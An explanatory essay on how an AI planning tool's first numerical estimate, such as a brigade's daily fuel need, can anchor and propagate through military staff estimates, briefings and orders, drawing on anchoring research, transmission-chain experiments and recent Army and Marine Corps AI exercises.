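# How a First Machine Estimate Spreads Through Military Staff Work and Group Discussion

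## What anchoring is and how a military staff builds estimates

A military headquarters plans operations through its staff, who are officers working in sections such as intelligence, operations and logistics. Each section supplies estimates in its own field, and many of these are numbers, such as how much fuel the force will burn or how long a column will take to reach a river. Software can now produce such numbers soon after an order arrives. Suppose a planning tool estimates that a brigade, a force of several thousand soldiers, will need 120,000 litres of fuel a day, and displays this figure before the logistics officers have opened their own consumption tables. They may still work out their own estimate, but only after seeing the tool's.

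A machine estimate is a number that a model, planning tool or AI system produces before the staff has made its own. In psychology, anchoring is the pull of a previously considered number on a later numerical judgment. In a headquarters, the machine estimate could become the baseline, the number that officers start from or compare later estimates against. Any error in it could then pass down the planning chain, which runs from the first estimate through the sections' estimates, the briefings, the decision and the order to later revisions.

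### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave the classic demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that were African countries. An experimenter first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to give an estimate. For the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25 among those who got 10 from the wheel and 45 among those who got 65. They had watched the wheel turn and had every reason to know that its number was irrelevant. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

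Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, later worked out a standard way to measure the pull. One group made its estimates without any anchor, and the experimenters then set the anchors for other participants at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. The anchoring index compares how far the answers moved with how far apart the anchors were:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

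For the wheel, this is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 20 ÷ 55, which is about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means people adopted it.

Trial judges, like military officers, make judgments in their own field, so they are a closer comparison than students guessing about the United Nations. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a study in which judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience read the materials of a rape case and the prosecutor's sentencing demand, which was 34 months for some and 12 for others. Those who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, a little over a third of the difference between the demands. All the judges knew that a computer science student had played the prosecutor. The demands influenced law students with no experience about as much. Other experiments in the review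 found that the effect could last a week and that warning people about it did not remove it. However, the judges decided alone, whereas a staff officer's number goes to colleagues who can challenge it.

An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw them in descending order, presumably because the first few multiplications give a larger result in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. A logistics officer who works out the fuel for two battalions and extrapolates to the rest is in a similar position, so removing the machine estimate would not remove every anchor.

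### Why it happens

Psychologists agree much more about the anchoring effect than about its cause. Tversky and Kahneman proposed insufficient adjustment, in which a person starts at the anchor, moves towards the answer and stops too soon. In one refinement, people stop at the near edge of the range they find acceptable. Someone estimating the freezing point of vodka might start from that of water, know that 0°C is too warm, and go down only until a temperature seems possible. Mussweiler and colleagues object that people have no reason to adjust from a plausible anchor, yet plausible anchors also shift estimates towards them. The objection is relevant to planning tools because the fuel figures they produce will usually look plausible.

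Recent evidence counts against this explanation. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, December 2025) tested a formal version of it, which predicts that people with less time to adjust will stay closer to the anchor. Four studies with 898 participants did not show this. In two of them, where people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options, anchoring did not appear at all. The researchers would discard the model in its current form but still think some kind of adjustment model is the most promising way forward.

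Mussweiler and Strack attribute anchoring to what people recall. On their account, which they call selective accessibility, an officer who asks whether the brigade needs more or less than 120,000 litres first considers whether 120,000 could be right. This brings to mind evidence that fits the figure, such as the long approach march or the engines idling overnight, and the officer bases the estimate on that evidence. In support of the account, anchors have less effect when the first question concerns a different dimension from the second, for example the height of the Brandenburg Gate and then its width. If the number alone caused the effect, changing the dimension should make no difference. But Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had failed to replicate a key result of the theory, and Bahník concluded in 2021 that anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor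 value.

Frederick and Mochon proposed a third explanation, scale distortion, in 2012. On this view, the anchor changes how a person uses the numbers but not how they picture the thing being estimated. Two officers may imagine the same convoy with the same tankers. If one of them has just considered 120,000 litres, 80,000 sounds small to that officer, who therefore writes down a larger number than the other.

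None of the three has won general acceptance. They would have different consequences for a staff, because on the memory account the officer's belief about the operation has changed, while on the scale account only the officer's description of it has. A fourth possibility is that people treat the number as a hint. That cannot explain the effect of a number from a wheel of fortune, but Mussweiler and colleagues accept that it may well explain the effect of anchors that are clearly relevant to the judgment. Their example is an experiment in which Northcraft and Neale gave estate agents a ten-page booklet about a house, with a listing price of either $65,900 or $83,900. The agents' valuations followed the listing price. Some of that movement may have been reasonable, since a listing price is some evidence of a house's value.

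### How much weight a machine estimate deserves

The same is true of the fuel figure. A planning tool works from vehicle counts, distances and consumption rates, and an officer who ignored its output would often do worse than one who used it. So a shift in the staff's number towards the machine's does not prove bias, and to judge whether there was any, one has to ask how far the number should have moved.

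The weight on the estimate is the share of a person's final number that comes from the number shown, from 0 to 1. If the weight is w, then

final estimate = w × machine estimate + (1 − w) × own estimate

Suppose that both estimates are unbiased, so that neither runs high or low on average, and that their errors are independent. The variance of the final estimate (its average squared error) is then w² times the machine's variance plus (1 − w)² times the variance of one's own estimate. It is smallest when

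w = variance of own estimate ÷ (variance of own estimate + variance of machine estimate)

The less reliable the officers' own figure, the more weight they should give the machine's. Suppose the logistics section's estimates have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 20,000 litres and the tool's have one of 10,000. The section's variance is then four times the tool's, so the best weight on the machine estimate is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. If the section's own figure is 100,000 litres and the tool's is 120,000, the best combination is 116,000. Its standard deviation is about 8,900 litres, lower than that of either figure alone. If the section instead reports 119,000, it has given the machine estimate a weight of 0.95. Anchoring is the excess weight of 0.15, which raises the estimate by 3,000 litres.

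By the same arithmetic, when two groups see different anchors but would otherwise have made the same estimates, their own contributions cancel and the anchoring index equals the weight given to the anchor. The people at the wheel therefore gave a weight of about 0.36 to a number that should have had none, so all of it was bias. The estate agents' bias is harder to measure because nobody knows exactly how much weight a listing price should get.

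The two assumptions behind the formula often fail in a headquarters. If the tool and the logistics section both use the same consumption table, any error in the table affects both figures, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In the example above, a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors would raise the best weight on the tool's figure to 1, because the section's figure would then add nothing useful. The formula also assumes that the officers have an independent figure of their own, but officers who saw 120,000 first may never have formed one.

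Bias in the tool causes a different problem. Suppose the tool assumes the brigade will drive on roads, but it will drive across country and need 145,000 litres, 25,000 more than the tool estimated. Officers who don't know this and give the estimate the sensible weight of 0.8 will take on 20,000 litres of the shortfall without reasoning badly. This is inherited error, meaning error in a number that comes from an earlier number used to make it. A wrong number can spread through a staff with or without anchoring, so evidence that it spread does not show whether anchoring or inherited error was the cause.

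### The planning process and the running estimate

The US Army uses the seven-step military decision-making process to turn an order from a higher headquarters into an order for its own units. The Army's manual *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), reissued in November 2024, governs the process. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, three officers who tried AI tools in a brigade planning exercise write that the commander frames the problem, chooses the approach and accepts the risk. The staff, they write, maintains the estimates, compares the options and turns the commander's guidance into orders.

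The process starts with receipt of the mission, when the higher headquarters' order arrives and the staff sends its subordinate units an initial warning order. Time is short from the outset because a standing rule reserves two-thirds of the available planning time for those subordinates. In the second step, mission analysis, the staff works out what the order requires, what limits it sets and what resources the unit has. A computed fuel requirement would normally enter at this step, if not earlier. In the third step the staff develops courses of action, which are different ways to carry out the mission, and in the fourth it war-games them, playing each one out against likely enemy responses.

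Tversky and Kahneman thought anchoring mattered especially for planning, because a plan usually needs several things to go right in a row. In one study, most people chose to bet on drawing a red marble seven times running from a bag that was 90 per cent red rather than on a single draw at even odds. The seven-draw bet wins only 48 per cent of the time. People seem to start from the 90 per cent chance of each draw and adjust too little. Planners who rate each stage of an operation as very likely to succeed may overestimate the whole operation's chances in the same way.

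The fifth step is comparison. The U.S. Army's staff reference guide, *ATP 5-0.2-1*, includes an example of a decision matrix, a table that scores the courses of action against common criteria. A matrix is poor at exposing an error shared by all the options. Suppose three courses of action appear to need 100,000, 120,000 and 140,000 litres of fuel a day, but each figure should be a quarter higher. Correcting the figures doesn't change the ranking on fuel. The error matters only when the figures are compared with a fixed limit. If there are tankers for 130,000 litres a day, two of the options appear feasible but only one is. Comparison can also be a formality. Brender, who has taught the process, describes in *Risk-Decision Methodology* (2025) staffs that habitually produce one course of action as directed, plus two throwaways. In the sixth step the commander approves a course of action, and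 in the seventh the staff writes and issues the order.

Throughout, each section keeps a running estimate, a continuously updated assessment of its own area, such as the enemy for the intelligence section or supply for the logistics section. *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, a 2024 paper by Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, published by the Army's lessons-learned centre, lists the contents that the 2022 manual calls for: facts, assumptions, the state of friendly forces down to two levels below, enemy activities and capabilities, civil considerations, and conclusions and recommendations with their risks.

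*Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (Marshall, 2011) quotes joint doctrine, which treats a fact as information known to be true, such as the verified position of a unit, and an assumption as a supposition that the staff takes as true in the absence of facts so that planning can continue. A computed fuel requirement combines facts, such as the number of vehicles, with assumptions about route and speed, so it fits neither category. The manual's template puts facts and assumptions under a single heading and has no separate entry for a calculated result or its margin of error. An officer who enters "120,000 litres a day" there has to label it a fact or an assumption, or leave it unlabelled, and a colleague who reads the entry later may not be able to tell which parts of the calculation were assumptions.

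Colleagues in other sections read these entries. The operations section needs the fuel figure to judge how far the brigade can advance before refueling, and supply convoy planners need it to work out how many tankers and escorts to send. Much of this exchange happens on paper or on a screen. Army advice published on DVIDS, the US military's media service, is to build running estimates that others can use in their own work when they cannot meet. This keeps planning moving, but a section can then adopt a number without speaking to the officers who produced it.

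Continuous updating should correct such a number in time, but staffs do not always update continuously. According to The Company Leader's *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* (2022), many staffs put their running estimates away after mission analysis, around the time the first fuel figure would have gone in. Villanueva and colleagues criticise meeting schedules under which sections update their estimates only once or twice a day. An older Army handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, says that units short of planning time often skip steps.

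Each battalion's staff begins its own receipt of mission from the brigade's order, so a fuel allocation that the brigade worked out from the tool's 120,000 litres reaches the battalions as part of their instructions. Once the operation is under way, the brigade changes its plan through fragmentary orders, as the U.S. Army's *FM 3-0* (2022) describes. These short orders amend parts of the original and leave the rest in force, including any figure that nobody has thought to recalculate.

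## How later estimates inherit the first number

A fuel figure that stays in force can affect later numbers in three ways. A supply planner may use it as an input to a calculation. An operations officer may start from it and adjust up or down to reach a judgment. A logistics officer who has worked out a separate figure may check that figure against the machine's. What happens to the error depends on which of these occurs. In an invented example for comparing them, a planning tool estimates that a brigade burns 60,000 US gallons of fuel a day. The true figure is 100,000, so the estimate is 40,000 gallons, or 40 per cent, too low.

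### The number as an input

The brigade's tankers carry 2,500 gallons each. The supply planners divide 60,000 by 2,500 and ask for 24 loads a day, when the brigade needs 40. They also divide its stock of 300,000 gallons by 60,000 and expect the stock to last five days, but it will last three. Both errors come from arithmetic rather than psychological pull, because a number entered into a formula gets a weight of 1 and its full error carries into the result.

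Whether the error looks larger or smaller afterwards depends on the formula. If r is the fractional error in the machine estimate, here −0.4, then anything proportional to the estimate, such as tanker loads, is also out by r. Days of supply have the estimate as the divisor, so

fractional error in days of supply = 1 ÷ (1 + r) − 1

With r at −0.4, this comes to 0.67, so the planners expect the stock to last two-thirds longer than it will. An overestimate of the same size would do less harm. At 140,000 gallons a day, they would expect the stock to last 2.1 days instead of three, an error of 29 per cent, and it would last longer than they planned.

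If an estimate of need is too low, subtracting it from the supply can make a shortage look like a surplus. Suppose the brigade has 32 tankers, each making one trip a day. By the tool's figure it has eight to spare, but it is actually eight short. A neighbouring unit might reasonably ask to borrow the eight that seem spare.

The error grows when planners multiply two factors that depend on the same wrong assumption. Take the tool that assumes road movement for a brigade that will go across country. Besides lowering its estimate of daily consumption, the assumption lowers its estimate of how long the operation will take, say to three days instead of five. The planners multiply 60,000 by 3 and order 180,000 gallons. The brigade needs 500,000. Two errors of 40 per cent have become one of 64 per cent, because

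combined fractional error = (1 + r₁) × (1 + r₂) − 1

The common assumption pushes both errors in the same direction. If they had separate causes, one might be high when the other was low.

Errors can also cancel. If the tool underestimates every battalion's fuel consumption by 40 per cent, the brigade can still divide its fuel fairly, because each battalion's share of the total is correct. Offsetting errors become a problem when someone corrects only one of them. If a tool puts fuel per mile 40 per cent too low and distance two-thirds too high, the total is exactly right, and an officer who then corrects only the distance will make it 40 per cent too low. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes a calculation by Laplace in the early 1800s that came within 2.5 per cent of the measured speed of sound. Laplace had used a theory of heat that physicists later abandoned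 and measurements that were 12 per cent off, and the errors cancelled.

Officers can correct an input only if they know it is there. The U.S. Army's *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge*, an article on the Army's new command-and-control software, says that instead of a spreadsheet of fuel reports, a commander might see that Bravo Company will need resupply in 18 hours at current consumption rates. If the rate used were 40 per cent too low, the company would need resupply in under 11 hours. A staff officer who repeats "18 hours" in a briefing also passes on that rate without stating it.

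The same thing happens between headquarters. Under US joint doctrine, subordinate commanders treat a higher headquarters' assumptions as true unless they have proof to the contrary, though they should challenge any that look unrealistic. A battalion that receives a fuel allocation based on 60,000 gallons will therefore normally plan on it. *3-21 Assumptions*, a lesson in Marine Corps University's planning course, tells staffs to record their assumptions and, where possible, send them to the higher headquarters for validation. This helps only if the staff has labelled the fuel figure an assumption.

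### The number as a starting point

Now suppose that officers treat 60,000 as a first guess and revise it in the light of what they know. With a weight of w on the number shown, each stage of the planning chain produces

new estimate = w × previous estimate + (1 − w) × new evidence

If the new evidence is accurate, each stage multiplies the error by w, so after n stages the error is wⁿ times the original. With w at 0.5, the shortfall halves at each stage, and the estimates are 80,000, 90,000 and 95,000. With w at 0.9, the correction is much slower. Three stages raise the estimate only to about 70,800, and it takes seven to remove half the error.

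This assumes that each stage sees only the estimate before it. But the machine estimate may still be on the display, or in the logistics section's running estimate, and officers may go back to it every time. Each stage then produces

new estimate = w × machine estimate + (1 − w) × new evidence

With the same weight and the same accurate evidence, every stage arrives at 80,000. The error drops to w times its original size at the first stage and stays there however many officers handle the number. An intermediate case is probably more realistic. If officers give weight a to the machine estimate and weight b to the previous stage's estimate, the error settles at a ÷ (1 − b) of its original size.

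| What officers combine with accurate new evidence | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous estimate, weight 0.5 | 80,000 | 90,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| Machine estimate and previous estimate, weight 0.25 each | 80,000 | 85,000 | 86,250 | 86,667 |
| Machine estimate, weight 0.5 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |

New evidence may itself be inaccurate. According to the U.S. Army's *Automating Reporting for Better AI*, soldiers still measure the fuel in a tanker with a wooden stick. When each stage sees only the previous estimate and the new evidence is wrong, the estimate's error settles at the error in the evidence instead of at zero. If every section's evidence is 20,000 gallons too low, for example because they all use the same peacetime consumption table, the estimate ends at 80,000 gallons even though nobody has consulted the tool again. A stage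 that adds no evidence, such as an officer copying the figure onto a slide, leaves the error unchanged.

Psychologists have run chains like this with people who saw only the latest estimate. Mayer and Heck (2025), in *Modeling dependent group judgments*, put 540 people into 27 chains of 20 and asked them to place 62 European cities on maps. The first person in a chain placed each city unaided. Everyone after that saw the previous person's placement and could keep or move it. The errors shrank along the chain, mostly in the first few steps, which is roughly the pattern repeated multiplication by w would give. Six people in a chain did better than the average of six people working alone, but at 20 the difference was no longer reliable. Mayer and Heck cite an earlier reanalysis of similar chains, which found that people gave considerable weight to the number shown and that this weight did not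 change along the chain.

Mayer and Heck also built a mathematical model of how individuals revise a number. In the model, people first decide whether to change the number, and they tend to keep one that looks plausible to them. If they change it, their new estimates centre on the weighted average above, with w close to 0 for an expert and close to 1 for a novice. For the fuel example, suppose that an officer of middling expertise, with w at 0.5, would make unaided guesses with a standard deviation of 40,000 gallons. The model then predicts that a strong officer, with w at 0.25, would change the tool's 60,000 more than nine times in ten, to about 90,000 on average. A weak officer, with w at 0.75, would change it less often, a little under half the time, and by less, to about 70,000 on average.

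The model assumes that people's own knowledge is right on average. When Mayer and Heck simulated people whose knowledge was biased in the same direction, chains did worse than the average of independent estimates, and the gap widened as the bias grew.

Another experiment deliberately started some chains with wrong numbers. Mayer, Broß and Heck (2023), in *Expertise determines frequency and accuracy of contributions in sequential collaboration*, had 457 people estimate the number of dots in a picture. They taught some of them a counting technique, which cut the average error from 56 to 27 per cent. The first person in each pair saw a number that was correct or was 35 or 70 per cent off, and the second saw the number the first had left. People changed the number more often the further off it was, so moderate errors were more likely than gross ones to be left unchanged. Trained people improved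 the number more than untrained people did. When an untrained person followed a trained one, the untrained person tended to make the number worse. Mixed pairs finished closer to the truth when the trained person came last.

The experiments support the claim that a chain of people can correct a bad first number when later people know something about the subject. Staff work often runs in the opposite order. The logistics section, which knows most about fuel, handles the figure early, and officers with other specialities then use it. The participants were also anonymous members of an online panel who believed that the numbers came from one another. They had no rank, no deadline and no way to ask the previous person where a number came from. The experiments therefore don't measure how much weight an officer would give a planning tool.

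### The number as a standard for checking

Officers can also inherit the error after making a separate estimate. Suppose the logistics section works from its own tables and gets 100,000 gallons. Next to the tool's 60,000 this looks like a mistake, so the officers go over it again. They find that they allowed for a lot of engine idling and a fairly large reserve, and they trim both. If they had got 65,000, they would have sent it on without rechecking it.

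The effect can be large even if each calculation is unbiased. Say that the section's results come out at 60,000, 80,000, 100,000, 120,000 or 140,000 equally often, depending on which reasonable allowances the officers choose. The average is 100,000, which is correct. But the section accepts only results within 25,000 gallons of the tool's figure and reworks the rest. If it keeps reworking until a result passes, it will report either 60,000 or 80,000, and 70,000 on average. If it reworks a rejected result once and then accepts whatever comes out, then

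average report = p × average of passing results + (1 − p) × average of all results

where p is the share of results that pass first time. Here p is 0.4, and the average report is 88,000.

The best evidence for this route comes from physics, where later measurements show how far off earlier ones were. In 1915 Einstein and de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, a magnetic property they expected to be 1, and got 1.02. The correct value is about 2, and as Jeng recounts, the American physicist Barnett had independently obtained 2.0 and 2.3 at around the same time. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, Barnett repeated the experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4. The historian Peter Galison suspects that Einstein and de Haas had corrected the flaws in their apparatus that raised the value but not those that lowered it.

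Barnett reasonably took Einstein's result seriously. A physicist who had found 2 and learned that Einstein had found 1 could sensibly have said that the answer was in doubt and perhaps somewhere in between. But Barnett's new values looked like independent measurements, so anyone who averaged them with Einstein's would have counted Einstein's error twice.

Ordinary mistakes can also favour the expected result. Jeng describes a review of 21 psychology studies, covering roughly 140,000 observations, in which about two-thirds of the recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis. Without bias, half would have. In the first measurement of the pressure of light, Nichols and Hull came within 1 per cent of the theoretical value only because of several arithmetic mistakes. Without those, the gap was 10 per cent. Jeng guesses that they would have checked more carefully if the mistakes had spoiled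 the agreement.

*A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance* (2007), on the distance to a neighbouring galaxy, lists the choices open to an investigator: which sources to take inputs from, which corrections to apply, and which data to leave out. It is easy, consciously or not, to choose ones that lead back to the popular value. Someone estimating fuel has similar choices about terrain, idling and reserves. But the effect isn't universal. *Not Normal* (2016) found that physics measurements agreed more closely when they were published close together in time, as one would expect if physicists were following each other, but the medical data in the same analysis showed no such pattern. A staff also has hours rather than the years physicists had, which leaves less time to rework an awkward result and perhaps more temptation to replace it with the tool's.

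### Why five matching estimates are not five confirmations

Suppose that five staff sections each report that the brigade will burn about 80,000 gallons a day. A commander could easily take this as strong support. But if each section gave half its weight to the machine estimate, the agreement comes largely from the tool. Each section's error has two parts:

section's error = w × machine's error + (1 − w) × section's own error

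Averaging the five reports reduces the sections' own errors, which differ, but not the error from the machine's estimate, which is the same in every report. If each section's own evidence is unbiased with a standard deviation of 20,000 gallons, the reports will scatter around 80,000 with a standard deviation of 10,000. Their average will have a standard error (its typical distance from 80,000) of about 4,500. Someone who didn't know about the tool would conclude that 100,000 was almost impossible.

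Reports that follow the tool more closely agree better with each other but are less accurate. At a weight of 0.9, they centre on 64,000 gallons and scatter by only 2,000.

There is a standard way to work out how much such reports are worth. If n estimates are equally reliable and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, then

equivalent number of independent estimates = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

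Suppose that, over many operations, the tool's errors are as large as a section's own and as likely to be high as low. With a weight of 0.5, half the variance in each report comes from the tool, and ρ is 0.5. Five sections are then worth 1.7 independent estimates, and adding more sections could never raise that above two. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that, in general, a set of dependent sources provides the same information as a smaller number of independent ones.

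Where the sections have used the machine estimate as an input, ρ is 1 and five reports give no more information than one. The supply planners' 24 tanker loads and the five days of stock agree because both were calculated from the same 60,000. A commander who asks whether the staff's numbers are consistent will be told, correctly, that they are. It would be more useful to ask what each section would have reported if the tool had given 140,000. In the example where the sections gave the tool's estimate half the weight, all five would have reported 120,000.

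### Machine products in an Army brigade's planning

The three officers who wrote for the Modern War Institute served on the staff of the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division. Their exercise was an April 2026 training rotation at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where brigades fight a resident opposing force. When the division's order arrived, an AI tool pulled out the tasks, constraints and deadlines. The officers write that the brigade sent its battalions a warning order within an hour. The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said it took under half an hour in a press briefing that Wright (2026) transcribed in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*.

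In mission analysis, a separate tool turned documents into a structured draft for the staff to refine. The officers say this changed the starting point, because the operations officer came to the briefing with a working product instead of a folder of notes. Later, the lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes. Half an hour afterwards, the staff had a first draft of the brigade order, written by an AI tool from the transcript. AI also drafted timelines and the tables that coordinate units' actions.

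The errors included wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that units use to coordinate their movement), names for control measures that did not exist, and time-distance calculations that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The staff uses those calculations to time other events, so if a column arrives an hour later than the timeline shows, every event timed from its arrival will also be an hour late unless someone has left slack. Differences of this size mattered in the brigade's own planning. The executive officer used AI to generate awkward questions for the staff, and one of the officers' examples is what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early.

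According to the officers, section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat AI output as validated. The brigade also did not use the AI tools to develop courses of action. In Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), Bell said this was because large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space. The plans officer, the operations officer and the commander instead worked out the concepts by hand at a map. That prevents a tool from proposing the plan, but people who plan by hand still use the figures from mission analysis.

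An experienced officer can check a wrong march time against a map, but other machine products at the rotation were harder to check. In Wright's transcript, Bell explains that each staff section built its own bot and trained it on doctrine, and that the intelligence section's bot processed more than 25,000 drone reports in ten days. That is over 100 an hour, day and night, which is more than any section chief could go through. A systematic mistake in counting enemy vehicles, for example, could therefore have entered the intelligence estimate without anyone noticing.

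The officers credit training and discipline for the catches and rule out luck, but their account can't establish that, because they could report only the errors that somebody noticed. If the tools had produced fifty wrong figures and the section chiefs had caught forty-five, the chiefs would not have known about the other five. The account doesn't give the number of calculations the tools made or their error rate, and it doesn't compare the staff with one that planned without the tools. The officers were also describing their own work, and one was the brigade's innovation officer. The account does establish that the tools made numerical errors large enough to matter and that experienced officers caught some of them.

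### The Marine Corps exercises

If catching errors depends on experience, it matters who uses the tools and for what. In early 2026, students at the Marine Corps' Expeditionary Warfare School built AI planning tools for an amphibious exercise, including one that consolidated sustainment calculations. Aich, a faculty member who helped lead the course, writes in *Leading Adaptation at the Point of Friction* that students with a strong grasp of planning quickly spotted invented information and weak assumptions. Weaker students often struggled to do so because the flawed products looked polished and tactically plausible. This matches the results of the laboratory chains, but it is a teacher's impression, not a measurement.

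The Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a large language model tool in four of its five planning exercises in 2024–25. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, used surveys and the vendor's usage data to study when students used it. Students used the tool mostly early on, especially in mission analysis, and were more likely to use it when working outside their own field. An artillery officer said he was much more eager to use it when assigned a role such as sustainment planner. In the largest exercise, where many students worked within their own speciality, they felt little need for the tool and often found its output redundant.

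On this evidence, students used the tool most at the step where a first fuel figure would normally enter the plan, and in unfamiliar roles, where they had good reason to seek help but were least equipped to notice a wrong figure. However, students in small groups often asked each other instead, which would have reduced the tool's influence on their numbers, whether or not it made those numbers more accurate.

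Chapa and Cantu see this mainly as a missed opportunity. They recommend workflows that require or encourage planners to compare their analysis with AI recommendations in every phase. The comparison could expose an old error if the tool has since taken in new evidence and gives a different answer. But if it gives 60,000 gallons again, planners will return to the machine's figure at every stage, and under that arrangement the error never shrinks.

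No one in these exercises recorded the numbers that would show how far a machine estimate had spread. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, come closest to describing the process. They report that a team at an Army War College game held on to a flawed AI plan, which one member defended by saying, "The machine said it was okay." But they call their evidence anecdotal, and it concerns a plan, not a number. Measuring how much weight an officer gave a machine estimate requires the officer's unaided estimate, the machine's estimate and the final one. The exercise files would contain the last two. An unaided estimate would exist only if someone had asked the officer for one before switching on the tool, or had given the same problem to similar officers without the tool.

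## How uncertainty is lost in briefings and summaries

In the fuel example so far, the planning tool has given a single number. Suppose a better tool estimates 60,000 gallons a day, with a likely range of 40,000 if the brigade keeps to the roads to 110,000 if it goes across country, and a one-in-four chance that consumption will exceed 75,000. The brigade will actually burn 100,000, which is within the range, so an officer who read the whole output would have had fair warning.

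The commander sees a slide. Between the tool and the slide, each person shortens the message a little:

| Who passes it on | What they pass on | What the next reader can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Planning tool | 60,000 gallons a day, range 40,000 to 110,000, depending on the route | The tool's data and formulas |
| Logistics officer, in the running estimate | About 60,000 gallons a day, mostly by road | The range |
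| Supply planner, in a note to operations | 60,000 gallons a day, five days in stock | The assumption about the route |
| Officer preparing the briefing | Fuel: 5 days | The daily rate |

If the next fuel convoy is due after four days, the slide shows a day to spare. But the stock of 300,000 gallons will last four days only if the brigade burns no more than 75,000 a day, and the tool's output gave a one-in-four chance that it would burn more. The slide leaves out that risk, even though everyone in the chain passed on something reasonable.

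*Organizations* (March and Simon, 1993), a classic of organisation theory first published in 1958, uses the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. People at the next level treat that conclusion as a fact, draw their own conclusion from it and pass on only that. Recipients can consider whether a message is consistent with itself and with other messages, and whether the sender is usually right, but they can't weigh evidence they never received.

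This gives considerable power to whoever is closest to the evidence. By leaving out the range, the logistics officer has in effect decided that the brigade can wait for the convoy, although the commander should decide whether to accept that risk. If the tool shows only one number, its designers have in effect made the same decision before any officer sees the figure.

### What people leave out when they pass on a message

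*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which information disappeared in this way. The researchers ran 15 chains of 7 to 12 people and analysed up to the first ten people in each. The first person spent 18 minutes reading six press articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, an antibacterial agent, and then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The researchers identified 61 separate pieces of information in the conversations and followed each one down its chain.

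In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the second position and three reached the end, all three distorted. People in the chain also introduced seven new pieces, and two of these were among the five in the final message. Losses were heaviest at the start. Later, each piece had about a one in five chance of disappearing at each step. The chains also became less alike. On average, 53 per cent of the content of one chain's first message was missing from another's, and by the tenth position 87 per cent was missing.

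Statements that triclosan was harmful outlasted statements that it was safe. The researchers' fitted curves imply that about 24 per cent of the negative statements remained at the tenth position, against 11 per cent of the positive ones. Speakers also shifted the message towards their own opinion. Those who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to drop the reassuring parts and add to the alarming ones, though the correlation was only 0.25.

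Listeners moved about 45 per cent of the way from their earlier opinion to the one the message conveyed. When Moussaïd and colleagues simulated longer chains on this basis, a balanced message passed among people who were all worried to begin with soon became alarming, and in the end it only reflected what they already believed. A staff convinced that the enemy is weak could distort an ambiguous estimate of enemy strength in the same way. However, the participants talked without notes, knew almost nothing about triclosan and got a flat fee regardless of accuracy, whereas a staff knows its subject and keeps written records.

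A later set of online experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, did pay people for accuracy and also distinguished a claim from the reasons for trusting it. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, played people recorded forecasts of house prices in a US city and of a retailer's revenue. Each predicted stronger or weaker growth, and the speaker sounded either reliable or unreliable. The participants then recorded their own versions, and other people listened to either an original or a retelling. A single retelling made listeners 34 per cent less sensitive to what the forecast predicted and 91 per cent less sensitive to how reliable it was. Listeners trusted good forecasts too little and poor ones too much, so they gave both about the same weight. In another version of the paper, Graeber and colleagues wrote more cautiously that retelling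 loses information about reliability more than twice as much as the claim itself.

Speakers tended to leave out the forecast's reliability because it didn't come to mind while they were talking. When the researchers asked them afterwards, they remembered how reliable the forecast was and rated this as no less important to pass on than the prediction. When text on the recording screen reminded speakers to convey both, the difference between the two disappeared. Lack of room doesn't explain the omission, because the longest tenth of the retellings were about as long as the originals, yet fewer than 30 per cent of them mentioned reliability.

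The main result also held when the forecasts included a numerical estimate and a percentage confidence, similar to a fuel figure with a margin of error. Staff officers may lose less than people leaving voice messages, because they write down much of what they pass on and can often go back to the original. But if people leave out the margin of error because they don't think of it at the right moment, writing may not help much, since the Army's template for running estimates has no entry for one.

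### Layering in the Iraq assessments

Professional analysts can also lose uncertainty in written work. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint assessment, of Iraq's weapons programmes. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that parts of the estimate suffered from "layering", which means building an assessment mainly on previous judgments, without much new reporting. The Committee considers layering legitimate and often useful, provided that analysts carry forward the doubts attached to the earlier judgments, but it found that they had not done so in this estimate.

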